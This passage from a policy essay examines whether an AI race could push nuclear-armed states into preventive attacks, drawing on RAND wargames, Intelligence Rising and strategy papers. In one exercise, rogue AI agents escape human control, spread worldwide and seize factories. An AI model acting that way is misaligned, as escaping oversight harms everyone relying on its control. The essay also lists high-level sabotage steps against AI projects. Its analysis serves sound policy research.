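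The claim that the lead would be permanent has the least support. The American nuclear monopoly didn't last, and the Soviets eventually built quieter submarines. Unless the leader stops it first, a rival that reaches the same AI capabilities later can use them to hide its forces. It can also restore much of its security with older technology. Self-improving AI might break this pattern by widening the gap faster than any rival could close it, but even a far more intelligent AI wouldn't necessarily be able to find a submarine that had left no trace.

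An AI lead is unlikely to let a country escape nuclear deterrence by the United States or Russia, and somewhat less unlikely to do so with China. With North Korea it is a real possibility, even with technology well short of superintelligence. Against a major power, the most plausible opportunity is a brief period in which the leading country has used better analysis and hacking to locate most of its rival's weapons, and the rival does not yet know that anything has changed. A leader who attacked in that period would be relying on an untested system to find the rest.

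## What players do in exercises about a race to AGI

In the past few years, several organizations have had officials and experts play out the kind of decision a president would face if a rival were on the verge of a decisive AI lead, much as Nitze's guests played out a crisis over Berlin. No president has yet had to make that decision.

An exercise about a race to AGI can provide evidence about nuclear restraint only if its players resemble the people who would advise a president and someone plays a rival who can retaliate. The players should be free to doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive. They should also be free to attack, and someone should record their reasons if they don't. RAND's exercises include some players who resemble presidential advisers but have no rival team. In another game, Intelligence Rising, players face human rivals and have launched attacks, but the accounts of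 those attacks give little detail.

### One committee and no rival

RAND calls its series the Day After AGI exercises. As Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) explain in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, each exercise takes two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 people usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. An expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. They discuss courses of action proposed by their fictional staffs and recommend one to the president. Then the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they discuss their options and make another recommendation.

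Because the exercises are short, RAND can run many of them. Rich Girven reported in October 2025 that the team had completed 52 runs in a year, using nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time, which works out at about 13 players a run. According to RAND's page *"Day After" AGI Games*, the number of simulations is now in the hundreds, compared with Pauly's 26.

The format is cheap to run partly because nobody plays China. RAND also writes the second turn in advance, so the players' advice can't change what happens next. A participant who recommends bombing a Chinese data center never learns how China responds, whereas a player who did something rash in the Berlin game could expect to learn the consequences within hours.

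RAND wanted to learn what a government would need in an AI crisis, not to measure the players' willingness to attack. Its reports therefore list the issues that divided the players, the capabilities they wished they had, and the plans they thought someone should write beforehand. A reader has to infer from those lists how cautious the players were.

Six of the 46 runs in four published reports are about the possibility that China will reach AGI first. The rest concern other dangers. *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) covers 26 runs about economic disruption, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten about biological threats. The other four are about AI agents that have escaped human control.

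### A Chinese program to reach AGI in a year

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) summarize those six runs in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. In the first turn, American intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American company asks for government support because it has crossed a threshold that it claims is AGI. The participants therefore start out worried that the United States will lose the race, then learn that it may have won, and never face a China that has AGI.

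Participants had to judge for themselves what China could do to the United States if it built AGI first, because RAND didn't tell them that the winner would dominate the loser. They disagreed. They wanted the government to be able to work out quickly whether AGI would bring a "durable first-mover advantage". A country could have such an advantage without being able to defeat nuclear retaliation.

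Participants who thought AGI would give the first mover an advantage tended to recommend a more aggressive response. Their view of the advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI development but might undermine "strategic and crisis stability" between the two countries. In nuclear strategy, those terms usually mean that neither side has a strong reason to strike first. So some participants were at least weighing an AI lead against the risk of a dangerous confrontation with a nuclear power, and those who believed more strongly in the first-mover advantage found that risk more acceptable.

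This is the most relevant finding in the RAND series, and it agrees with the formal models. But the participants came with their own beliefs. Someone who has distrusted China for 20 years may be more inclined both to think that losing the race would be fatal and to recommend tough measures, so changing their mind about AGI wouldn't necessarily change their advice. To separate the effect of beliefs about AGI from the effect of existing distrust, RAND would have had to give randomly chosen groups different assessments of what AGI could do.

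An "aggressive" response also need not be an attack. Participants often favored more capital investment, looser energy rules, and giving AI companies access to sensitive or classified data, all of which a government can do without harming anyone else's program. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Countering China's progress could mean anything from export controls to sabotage, and only the violent measures are relevant to preventive attack.

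Participants who emphasized safety were instead prepared to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Both groups behaved much as the model by Abraham and colleagues would predict. The six runs also show that experienced people given the same briefing can disagree about whether coming second or the shared danger is worse. A government may therefore have no single belief about AGI, and its policy may depend on who takes part in the decision.

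The participants who expected a first-mover advantage also wanted to act faster than the government's usual procedures allow. Their haste could matter as much as their enthusiasm for tough measures. In 1964 the United States had time for Robert Johnson's discouraging study of an attack on China's nuclear facilities. A committee that believes it has two weeks is likely to skip such a study, and may attack a program without realizing that the attack would only delay it.

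Participants questioned whether China's 12-month timetable was credible and whether the American company had really built what it claimed. Under the simple attack rule, doubts about whether the rival was close to winning should have made an attack less attractive. In a real crisis, though, an impatient adviser could use the same doubts to argue for acting before it was too late.

### When China might be to blame

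The Robot Insurgency scenario has no race to AGI, but for one turn the players have reason to think that China has attacked them. A huge cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and parts of the water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks occur around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the government learns that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. They have spread through computer systems worldwide and have begun taking over factories.

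RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Of the 50 participants, seven were current or former senior officials and ten were current or former government staff. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Nine of the 12 people in the third run were junior analysts, while all 11 in the fourth had government experience.

Smith and colleagues report the results of the four runs together, so readers can't tell whether the officials were more cautious than the junior analysts. The comparison would have been useful because Cold War officials were much more cautious than students in similar games. But RAND slightly changed the scenario and the options between runs, so differences between the groups might have been hard to interpret anyway.

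In every run, participants tried to work out who was behind the attack, because their policy toward China depended on the answer. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks and stop the AI from spreading.

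The United States can't easily mobilize against China while asking for its help. Participants saw this and looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be infected. In all four runs they also wanted a back channel to Beijing, set up before any crisis, for dealing with rogue AI. They showed restraint because they didn't know whom to blame, and false evidence against China could have ended that restraint.

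When the RAND participants didn't know whether more attacks were coming, however, they leaned toward more aggressive responses and toward preventive measures that would themselves be disruptive. A different uncertainty, about whether their own strike would succeed, had restrained players in the rocket experiment. A state that is behind in AI would face both kinds of uncertainty at once, and neither exercise shows which would have the stronger effect.

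The report on the Robot Insurgency runs doesn't mention nuclear retaliation. Participants discussed an act of war by a nuclear power and a mobilization in the Taiwan Strait, but the issues, capabilities and plans that RAND recorded don't include the possibility that China might use nuclear weapons. Participants did think about deterrence, but mainly about deterring others, and they asked for ways to keep China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis.

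The participants may still have feared Chinese missiles. RAND's notetakers were listening for gaps in American preparedness, and China's nuclear arsenal isn't one. The arsenal may also have been too obvious to mention. Still, a live Chinese team could easily have brought it up, and the Americans would have had to answer.

The second turn gives another example of what a rival team might have added. All four groups wanted to attack the rogue agents but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics. The report doesn't specify whether participants meant a nuclear bomb exploded high above the Earth, which is the most powerful weapon of this kind, or a smaller non-nuclear one. If a nuclear one were used, the Chinese government might not believe that the rogue agents were the target.

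### Games with a live rival

In Intelligence Rising, players compete against other players. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025) describes a typical game as having four teams, some of which represent governments such as the United States and China. The other teams usually play technology companies such as Google or Baidu. By 2024, Intelligence Rising's facilitators had overseen 43 games in four years.

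Axios reports that in these games, governments that think they are falling behind "sometimes resort to military action" to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI", and that the games' developers say this concern has been growing over time. These are preventive attacks as defined here, and the players who chose them had live opponents in the room. International agreements also came up repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would last. Companies tended to stress safety to governments but give it low priority internally.

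"Sometimes" could mean three games out of 43 or 20 out of 43, and it doesn't indicate what the attackers expected to happen next. Some may have thought the leader wouldn't use nuclear weapons over a lost data center. Others may have expected nuclear war and preferred it to submission. Only the second group's choice would show that a decisive lead can overcome the fear of retaliation. The governments that fell behind and did nothing are just as important, because their reasons would show whether that fear still deterred attacks.

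The developers based their findings on the experience of people who had run the games. Facilitators who have watched dozens of games will notice patterns that a newcomer would miss, but they will also remember a game that led to war over Taiwan better than one that ended in inconclusive talks. Even Pauly's coding, which relied on written records, was open to dispute.

A facilitator can also influence how violent a game becomes. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks to an Unstable World* describes a game in Paris played by 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator told the players that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the world's most advanced chips are made. He may well have been right, but any invasion that followed would have reflected his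 theory of Chinese behavior as well as the players' choices, much like the fighting in MIT's 1960 game.

The way a game ends also affects how people play. If players expect the game to end when somebody deploys transformative AI, those who are behind have no future to protect and can start a war in the last half hour without facing the consequences. A few players in the rocket experiment did strike in the final round. Real governments have no such final round, though a leader who expects a rival to dominate his country permanently might feel that he is in one.

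The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when writing its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. The scenario has two endings, and neither includes a nuclear war between the United States and China. At one point American officials consider threatening strikes on Chinese data centers, which might bring China into a treaty, but they recognize that such strikes would mean large-scale attacks on the Chinese mainland. The group chose the path it found most plausible, so the scenario doesn't show how many of the exercises ended in war, sabotage or agreement.

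| Exercise | Runs | Does someone play the rival? | Can players attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | No | They can only advise |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | No | They can only advise |
| Intelligence Rising | 43 by 2024 | Yes | Yes, and some have |

### What the rules can and can't show

If the rules of an exercise say that the first team to reach AGI wins everything, the designer has already decided that a decisive lead is possible. If players then attack, they are responding to something that is true by rule within the game. A real president would hear the same claim from an adviser, and could reply that the adviser has been wrong before and that China has hundreds of missiles.

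A game that declares the lead decisive can still be useful because it shows what people do if they are certain that losing the race means permanent defeat. It can't show how many leaders would become certain. Two Moonshots is better suited to that question because it left the participants to make up their own minds, and they split. If the split is typical, a game that declares the lead decisive will make preventive attack look more common than it would be.

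RAND's format has the opposite weakness, in that it has no rival team. An adviser who recommends force against China may face objections from American colleagues, but no Chinese team can respond by destroying Seattle in the game. This could make players bolder, or it could make them more cautious because nobody is threatening or provoking them. RAND can't know which effect is stronger without running the same scenario with and without a rival team.

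### A game that would test the question

Interest in the subject is growing. RAND included Breakwater, a game about the rivalry, in its April 2026 publication *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. In August the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) urged policymakers to hold an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. Such an exercise would be most informative if its designers borrowed from the cyber experiment by Schneider and colleagues and varied one belief at a time.

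Two live teams would play a leader and a laggard, both with nuclear weapons that would survive an attack. In one version, the laggard's intelligence agencies would conclude that the leader's AI will soon make its dominance permanent and its territory safe from retaliation. In the other, they would expect the lead to be large but temporary. Players could reject either assessment. Before the first move, each player would privately write down how likely they thought permanent domination was. The designers could then check whether the briefing had changed anyone's mind, and whether the players who believed permanent domination was likely were the ones who wanted to attack.

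The laggard would need a realistic range of options, from negotiation and theft to deniable sabotage, missile strikes on data centers and nuclear attack. Theft is easy to overlook, but a team that can catch up by stealing has less reason to attack. CNAS also recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI if China gets it first. The leader would then be free to respond in any way, including with nuclear weapons, and play would continue well past the arrival of AGI so that all players had to deal with the consequences.

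Players would also write down their reasons privately before discussing them, which would make it easier to admit that they were afraid or found the idea monstrous. The designers would then run the same two versions with a leader that has no nuclear weapons. If belief in a decisive lead made laggards attack this leader but not the nuclear-armed one, assured retaliation would still have deterred players who held that belief. If they attacked both equally often, retaliation would no longer have been a deterrent.

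This would take many games. Suppose 20 percent of laggards attack a nuclear-armed leader when they expect its lead to be temporary, and 40 percent do so when they expect it to be permanent. The designers would need about 80 runs of each version to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference. If the rates were 20 and 60 percent, about 20 runs of each would be enough. Schneider and colleagues ran 115 games and RAND has run hundreds, so 160 runs are possible with short games, but not with games that occupy cabinet officers for a long weekend.

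Finding people to play China's leaders may be harder than finding the time. Stanley Hoffmann's objection to letting Americans play the Soviets also applies here. An American team playing a China that was behind in the race would have to guess how much Chinese leaders fear domination and how much destruction they would accept to prevent it. If the team guessed wrong, the designers could get the same wrong answer every time, even if they ran the game 160 times.

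## Whether belief in a decisive lead would bring preventive attack

An AI lead probably can't protect its holder from Russian or Chinese nuclear weapons, but a government that thinks otherwise could start a war. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq largely because American officials believed it had chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Inspectors found no stockpiles of these weapons after the invasion.

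A state that is behind in the AI race might wrongly think its rival is about to dominate it forever, and attack the rival's data centers. A state that is ahead might wrongly think its AI has located every enemy warhead, and attack them. The attack on warheads would probably kill far more people. But the first mistake is easier to make, because the state that is behind has to judge a secret program in another country, while the leader can at least test its own systems.

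### The conditions for an attack

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask how rapid progress toward AGI would affect relations between states, and leave the technical forecasts to others. The later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, widens the subject slightly from preventive war to preventive attacks, which include strikes that never grow into a war.

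The newsletter Import AI quotes the framework's four variables from the later version: the kind of power shift a state expects, how well each way of attacking would work, what the state would lose by using it, and whether the state thinks conflict with its rival is inevitable.

Burdette and Demelash find that attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring both explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. A leader could easily hold one of these beliefs without the others. China's economy has grown enormously since 1980, for example, and no American government attacked China to stop it. That growth took decades and left the American nuclear deterrent intact.

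The second and third variables depend on the kind of attack. Sabotage and hacking are relatively safe for the attacker, but they may not stop a program for long. Missile strikes would do more damage but carry a much greater risk of war. A government might therefore fear its rival's program intensely and still find no attack that is both safe and effective enough.

The simple attack rule from the formal models left implicit the fourth variable, which is the chance that a rival with a decisive lead would use it to dominate. In 1945 the United States could soon have destroyed Britain, but Britain did not bomb the American nuclear program because it did not expect the United States to do so. Suppose a state is 90 percent sure that its rival will gain a decisive lead and gives an attack an 80 percent chance of preventing that. Domination would be a loss of 100, and attacking adds an expected loss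 of 32. If the state is certain that the rival would use its lead to dominate, an attack avoids an expected loss of 72 and is worth the risk. If it puts that chance at only 40 percent, the avoided loss falls to 28.8 and the attack is no longer worthwhile, so the decision can depend as much on distrust as on technology.

After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash judge the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

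That ranking is plausible, even though the laggard is the one facing domination. A state that already has AGI knows the technology works and may have better cyberweapons to attack with. It may also need only a short delay, if it is improving its systems faster than the rival can rebuild. But a state that loses its monopoly falls back to equality with its rival, which is much less frightening than subjugation. The United States was in roughly this position from 1945 to 1949 and let the Soviet Union catch up, so the closest precedent counts against the ranking.

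Even a low probability of attack can be worth worrying about, because the target would be a country with nuclear weapons and the risk accumulates. If the chance of an attack were 1 percent a year, it would be almost 10 percent over a decade.

The findings also create a problem for government advisers. If leaders are more likely to attack when they believe AGI will be extremely powerful, then explaining its power to them could make an attack more likely. Import AI calls this a trap, though it notes that most people would think it crazy to keep leaders uninformed. Those people would probably be right, because an uninformed leader might dismiss AGI for years, then suddenly become alarmed and believe every claim about it, with no time to check which were true.

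### How the case for racing implies a case for war

People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments know it would. Katzke and Futerman don't claim that either assumption is true, but argue that if both are, a race would be extremely dangerous.

They also say the military assumption requires a sudden jump in capability, because rivals could match a gradual improvement or interfere before it was complete. The new capability must also defeat nuclear retaliation. A Chinese government that believed all this would expect an American project to end China's ability to defend itself, and would have to act before the project succeeded.

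Attacking the United States could also end in China's destruction, and Katzke and Futerman agree that full nuclear retaliation would be a comparable threat. But they think China might expect to keep the war limited by using cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even small nuclear weapons. American leaders would want to avoid a nuclear war too, so retaliation would not be certain. The attack would only have to destroy enough American AI to remove the lead. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a non-nuclear option may make an attack more likely, because it seems less likely to provoke a full-scale response.

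That expectation could easily be wrong, as it was in Proud Prophet. But the danger Katzke and Futerman describe requires only that leaders find a limited attack plausible, and the players in that game did.

Katzke and Futerman consider three cases in which a state could race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not realize how important superintelligence is, it might keep the project secret, or its rivals might think they can still win. Katzke and Futerman dismiss the first because it contradicts the assumption that governments are well informed, and the second because a project on this scale would be nearly impossible to hide. The third requires a close race, so the state could not count on winning.

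The race is now fairly close, with the best Chinese models some months behind. A Chinese leader who believed that winning would bring a decisive advantage could still hope to win, and bombing American data centers would risk everything to stop a competitor he might beat. If this argument is right, the danger will increase if the American lead grows. That is a problem for Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wanted a large American lead partly so that the United States would have time to slow down and work on safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, object that he seems to assume China would let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first.

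Rendall and colleagues see three dangers in a race: a rival may win it, it may start a war, and humanity may lose control of the winning system. They give several reasons to doubt that states would start a war by attacking a rival, but think leaders might still risk nuclear war rather than accept a rival's decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were plainly improving itself rapidly.

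Their precedent is the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, but it supports them only in part. Kennedy did accept a serious risk of war to prevent a change in the military balance, a far smaller threat than permanent domination. But he chose a naval blockade over the air strikes that his military advisers wanted, and he secretly agreed to remove American Jupiter missiles from Turkey. He also had photographs of the missiles, whereas a president trying to stop an AI program might have little more than an intelligence agency's guess about what the program's computers were doing.

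Rendall and colleagues think this difficulty makes the race more dangerous in another way. Analysts can count aircraft and missiles, but they cannot measure AI capabilities well, so two governments could look at the same systems, disagree about who is ahead, and each expect to win a war. One might also enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already hacked its networks.

Taiwan's chip factories add to the danger. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis there more likely to turn into war. China could also slow American AI by cutting off Taiwan's chip exports, which would be easier to order than a strike on Virginia or Texas but could still lead to war between the two countries.

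Karl Mueller's *Heeding the Risks* (RAND, 2025) argues that uncertainty about AGI could either increase or reduce the pressure to attack. Leaders who don't know what AGI will do can imagine the worst, which might make the pressure especially strong. But they might also hesitate to take great risks when they can't tell how large or how close the danger is. Mueller doesn't claim to know which effect would be stronger, and the rocket experiment and RAND's exercises support opposite answers. He advises governments to take the problem seriously both before and after AGI emerges.

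### Why a frightened government might still wait

A leader may not believe the warnings. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers with no experience of superintelligence to dismiss it as science fiction. They consider this dangerous because such leaders will neglect safety, but admit that it also makes preventive war less likely. This protection may not last, because AI systems have proved famous conjectures and write most of the code at the leading laboratories, which makes superintelligence harder to dismiss than it was in 2023.

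A leader who believed the warnings would still have to justify a war over something that looks harmless. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either superpower attacking a nuclear-armed rival to stop what appears to be peaceful activity. From the outside, a data center training a dangerous system looks much like one answering everyday questions. The attacker's allies would see only destroyed office equipment, because the attack would also have destroyed the proof that it was necessary.

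Deciding when to attack is just as difficult. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) published the findings of a meeting on AGI that included two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, and experts from RAND and the Carnegie Endowment. Participants broadly agreed that advanced AI could threaten national security and global stability, but they expected the risks to grow as systems gained new abilities rather than depend on a single milestone. If they are right, an intelligence agency may never be able to report that a rival will have AGI next month.

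The attack rule helps show how much a government can gain by waiting for better information. Suppose it thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is about to dominate it. As before, domination is a loss of 100, an attack has an 80 percent chance of preventing it, and attacking adds an expected loss of 32. Attacking today avoids an expected loss of 40, for a net gain of 8. But suppose the government would learn in six months whether the threat is real. It could then attack for a net gain of 48 if the threat was real, and avoid a pointless war if it wasn't. With an even chance of each, waiting is worth 24, three times as much as attacking now.

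Waiting is the better choice unless the chance of a successful attack would fall below 48 percent in the meantime. A government would have good reason to delay unless it thought the opportunity was disappearing, perhaps because the rival was moving its computers underground. But waiting would gain it nothing if it expected to be just as confused in six months.

An attack may also fail to solve the problem even if every missile hits its target. A US attack in 1964 would not have stopped China's nuclear program for good, and Iraq responded to the bombing of Osirak with a larger secret program. An AI program may recover faster than either, because researchers can copy a model and store it anywhere. Suppose an attack has an 80 percent chance of destroying the data centers, but the resulting delay prevents domination only one time in four. The attack then has a 20 percent chance of preventing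 domination. Even for a state 90 percent sure of being dominated, it would avoid an expected loss of 18, which is less than the 32 it would add.

Delaying a rival is worth more to a state that is close to AGI itself. If China were four months behind and could set American laboratories back by a year, it might win the race. This is probably the most rational motive for attacking an AI program, and it applies only to an attacker that is close behind and confident that the United States could not do the same damage in return.

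Most laggards could take the less drastic step of copying the leader. Mueller raised this possibility for China, and Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. A government can copy without deciding whether the most alarming forecasts are true, because a copy is useful even if AGI turns out to be an ordinary commercial technology, whereas an attack makes sense only if AGI is decisive. However, a spy who steals a model six weeks after it has begun to design its own successors may be too late, so copying is least reassuring in a sudden takeoff, when a state would be most tempted to attack.

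Governments could also respond to the same fears by cooperating. Researchers at RAND accept that AGI could push competition toward conflict, but argue it would also give the United States and China reasons to reduce the risks together. Both want to avoid an accidental war, and neither can control every dangerous use of AI alone.

These arguments make a low estimate reasonable. *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*, a 2025 article, reaches the same judgment. But nearly all of the arguments concern bombing. They are much weaker reasons to doubt that a country would launch a cyberattack it expected to be able to deny, and such an attack could still escalate if the victim traced it and retaliated.

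### The dispute over an American plan

CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), the report that called for an exercise on stopping a Chinese AGI program, also brought the idea of attacking Chinese data centers into public debate. Its author is Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. Newspapers soon described the report as a proposal to bomb China, and people responded without distinguishing between what Stokes had written, what he later said and how headlines presented both.

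In the report, Stokes assumes a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when that will be. He doesn't think building it first would automatically bring dominance. The winner would have to turn AGI into wealth, weapons or influence at a reasonable cost, and might sometimes fail. He discusses five ways AGI could change the balance of power:

- faster economic growth
- control over the information people see
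- new military capabilities
- a large-scale loss of control over AI
- the political effects that follow from the others

Stokes also describes four stages: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it, and both have it. A preventive attack on the rival's program would be most likely when one state is about to get AGI. But he warns that the stages may be hard to tell apart if nobody can observe exactly when AGI arrives.

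None of the nine recommendations in his executive summary is to bomb anything. They include the exercise, the preparations for stealing China's AGI, and diplomatic channels with China that have AGI on the agenda.

Stokes discusses force when he describes what a state could do if it fell behind. According to *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026), he wrote that such a state could sabotage its rival's systems through infiltration or hacking, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He also wrote that the state could destroy data centers with conventional weapons. A French article, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager des frappes militaires*, quotes his warning that this would be the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

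Stokes went further at an online event on September 3. He said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need for such actions. He compared this to how earlier officials learned about nuclear weapons and reasoned from the science to the policy. Wilkins quotes this remark straight after a sentence about bombing from the report, so a reader could easily think Stokes wrote both.

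The headline of Collins (2026), *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, turned a recommendation to study the question into an instruction. A video report from the Shanghai news outlet 看看新闻, *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), presented the proposal as evidence of American malice. Its title quotes a Chinese AI expert who attributed the talk of attacks to American anxiety.

Some critics objected to the proposed strikes themselves. 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article on a Chinese-language site in Canada, quotes the American arms analyst William Hartung. He warned that any strike on Chinese data centers could start a war between two nuclear powers, and he called it extremely reckless to attack them over how China might use them in the future. The article acknowledges that a think tank's report is not an American government decision, but argues that discussing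 such strikes openly still damages relations.

Hartung's objection is strong against bombing but weaker against an exercise. Robert Johnson's careful 1964 study helped show how little an attack on China's nuclear program would achieve, and an honest exercise might do the same for an attack on an AI program. A president who first hears about the option during a crisis is more likely to overrate it than one whose staff has already found its flaws.

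The objection to publicity is harder to answer. Chinese planners can't be sure whether an American who talks about target lists speaks only for himself. They might respond by drawing up a list of their own or by hiding their data centers, which would leave American intelligence less certain and more alarmed. Schelling's burglar and householder frighten each other in the same way. A private exercise would have most of the benefits Stokes wants and would alarm Beijing less, unless it leaked.

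### What American leaders appear to believe

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *U.S. China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) recommended that Congress fund a program like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. The commission advises Congress but doesn't make policy. Writing a month later, Katzke and Futerman thought that most American policymakers still wanted a general technological lead over China rather than superintelligence in particular.

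American leaders have since talked much more about winning. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his insistence that the United States is leading China and will stay ahead. His administration published an AI plan titled *Winning the Race* in 2025 and has declared "global AI dominance" its goal.

Those statements could express a belief that the first country to reach AGI will rule the others, but they would fit a trade war just as well. Presidents have promised to win races in steel, space and semiconductors without expecting the loser to surrender. The administration's conduct suggests that it, too, has a milder contest in mind. As Rendall and colleagues point out, it has loosened export controls several times and allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. It would hardly have allowed those sales if it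 were convinced that Chinese AI could end American independence.

Trump also discussed AI with Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, and the two leaders told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Trump's belief that the United States is ahead may discourage an attack, since a leader who expects to win has little reason to start a war. The danger would grow if China suddenly overtook the United States, because a president who had told the public that the winner takes everything would struggle to explain why losing was acceptable.

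### What Chinese leaders appear to believe

Western analysts disagree about whether the Chinese government is trying to build AGI. The Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research group, argues that it is. Beijing and several provinces began to include AGI in local programs in 2020, and the national "AI+" plan of August 2025 tied AGI-related targets to the country's modernization. According to the foundation, Chinese leaders see advanced research and the spread of AI through the economy as parts of one policy. The web version, *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, traces the goal to a 2017 national plan that mentions mathematical models and theory for "general artificial intelligence".

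The wording is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Chinese term translated as AGI can also mean general-purpose AI. An official who uses it may mean a system that can do many kinds of office work. In 2017 almost nobody in any government was planning for machines that could replace most human workers.

Other analysts read the same policies as a plan to use AI widely. American Affairs reports that perhaps the most influential view in China is that AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology that makes a country rich by spreading through its factories and hospitals. Another group of Chinese experts expects AGI to come from robots and vehicles that learn from the physical world, and doubts that larger language models will achieve it. The American Enterprise Institute also argues that Beijing puts adoption ahead of AGI. In the official account it translates, Xi urged closer ties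 between AI research and industry and said that AI could become "an international public good" for all humanity.

That last phrase doesn't prove what Xi privately thinks, since a leader who planned to dominate the world with AI would probably say something similar. But the emphasis on industry appears in budgets and targets as well as speeches. Stokes, who has no reason to play down the Chinese threat, concludes that China's approach is a messy mixture. He finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide Chinese AI work as it does in Silicon Valley, and he thinks it may never do so.

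Rendall and colleagues go further and doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who argues that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance comes almost entirely from people connected to the United States. They warn that the story could come true, because Chinese leaders who keep hearing that America is racing to dominate them may decide they must race too.

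If Chinese leaders mainly think of AI as a technology like electricity, they have little reason to attack American data centers. A country that gets electricity a few months late doesn't lose its independence. Katzke and Futerman dismissed this exception, in which a rival doesn't believe in a decisive advantage, but it may contribute a good deal to keeping the peace. It depends on the views of a few people in Beijing, who could change their minds quickly after one alarming briefing.

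Chinese leaders could also come to fear AI itself, if they thought its makers would lose control of it. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, this fear raises the expected harm to both sides from racing and makes restraint easier to sustain, especially if American leaders feel it too. But the fear could also give Chinese leaders a reason to attack. If they thought an American laboratory was about to release something that could kill everyone, they could want the laboratory stopped even if they didn't believe that the United States had a decisive lead or was hostile.

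## Proposals to restore restraint in an AI race

Under the simple attack rule, a state that is behind attacks when the loss it expects to avoid exceeds the loss that attacking adds. Preventing the attack requires changing that comparison. The rival could stop short of a decisive lead, the attack could become less likely to work or more harmful to the attacker, or losing the race could become less frightening. Strategists have proposed changes of each kind, but some proposals conflict, since one group wants AI projects to stay easy to sabotage and another wants to protect them.

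### Keeping AI projects vulnerable

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) extend the idea of mutual vulnerability from cities to AI projects. They think neither the United States nor China can now protect its most advanced projects from sabotage by the other. They use the term mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) for the standoff that would follow if both governments accepted this.

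Each state begins by watching the other's AI developers. Hendrycks and colleagues write that, to spy on most companies, a state needs only an undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in the messaging program Slack. The most alarming discovery would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. Suppose a laboratory ran 10,000 copies of an AI that did world-class research 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year, and a rival a few months behind might never catch up.

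A state acts once it decides that a rival's project is too dangerous to tolerate. The rival might control its new system and use it to dominate everyone else, or it might lose control of the system and endanger everyone, itself included. Either fear could start the sabotage, which would get more severe if the project continued:

| Step | What a state might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read developers' messages and break into their phones and offices |
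| Covert sabotage | Steal models, quietly spoil training runs, make chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Delete code, or disable data centers and the power plants that supply them |
| Physical attack | Strike data centers or power plants |
| Wider hostilities | Attack many data centers, or threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI |

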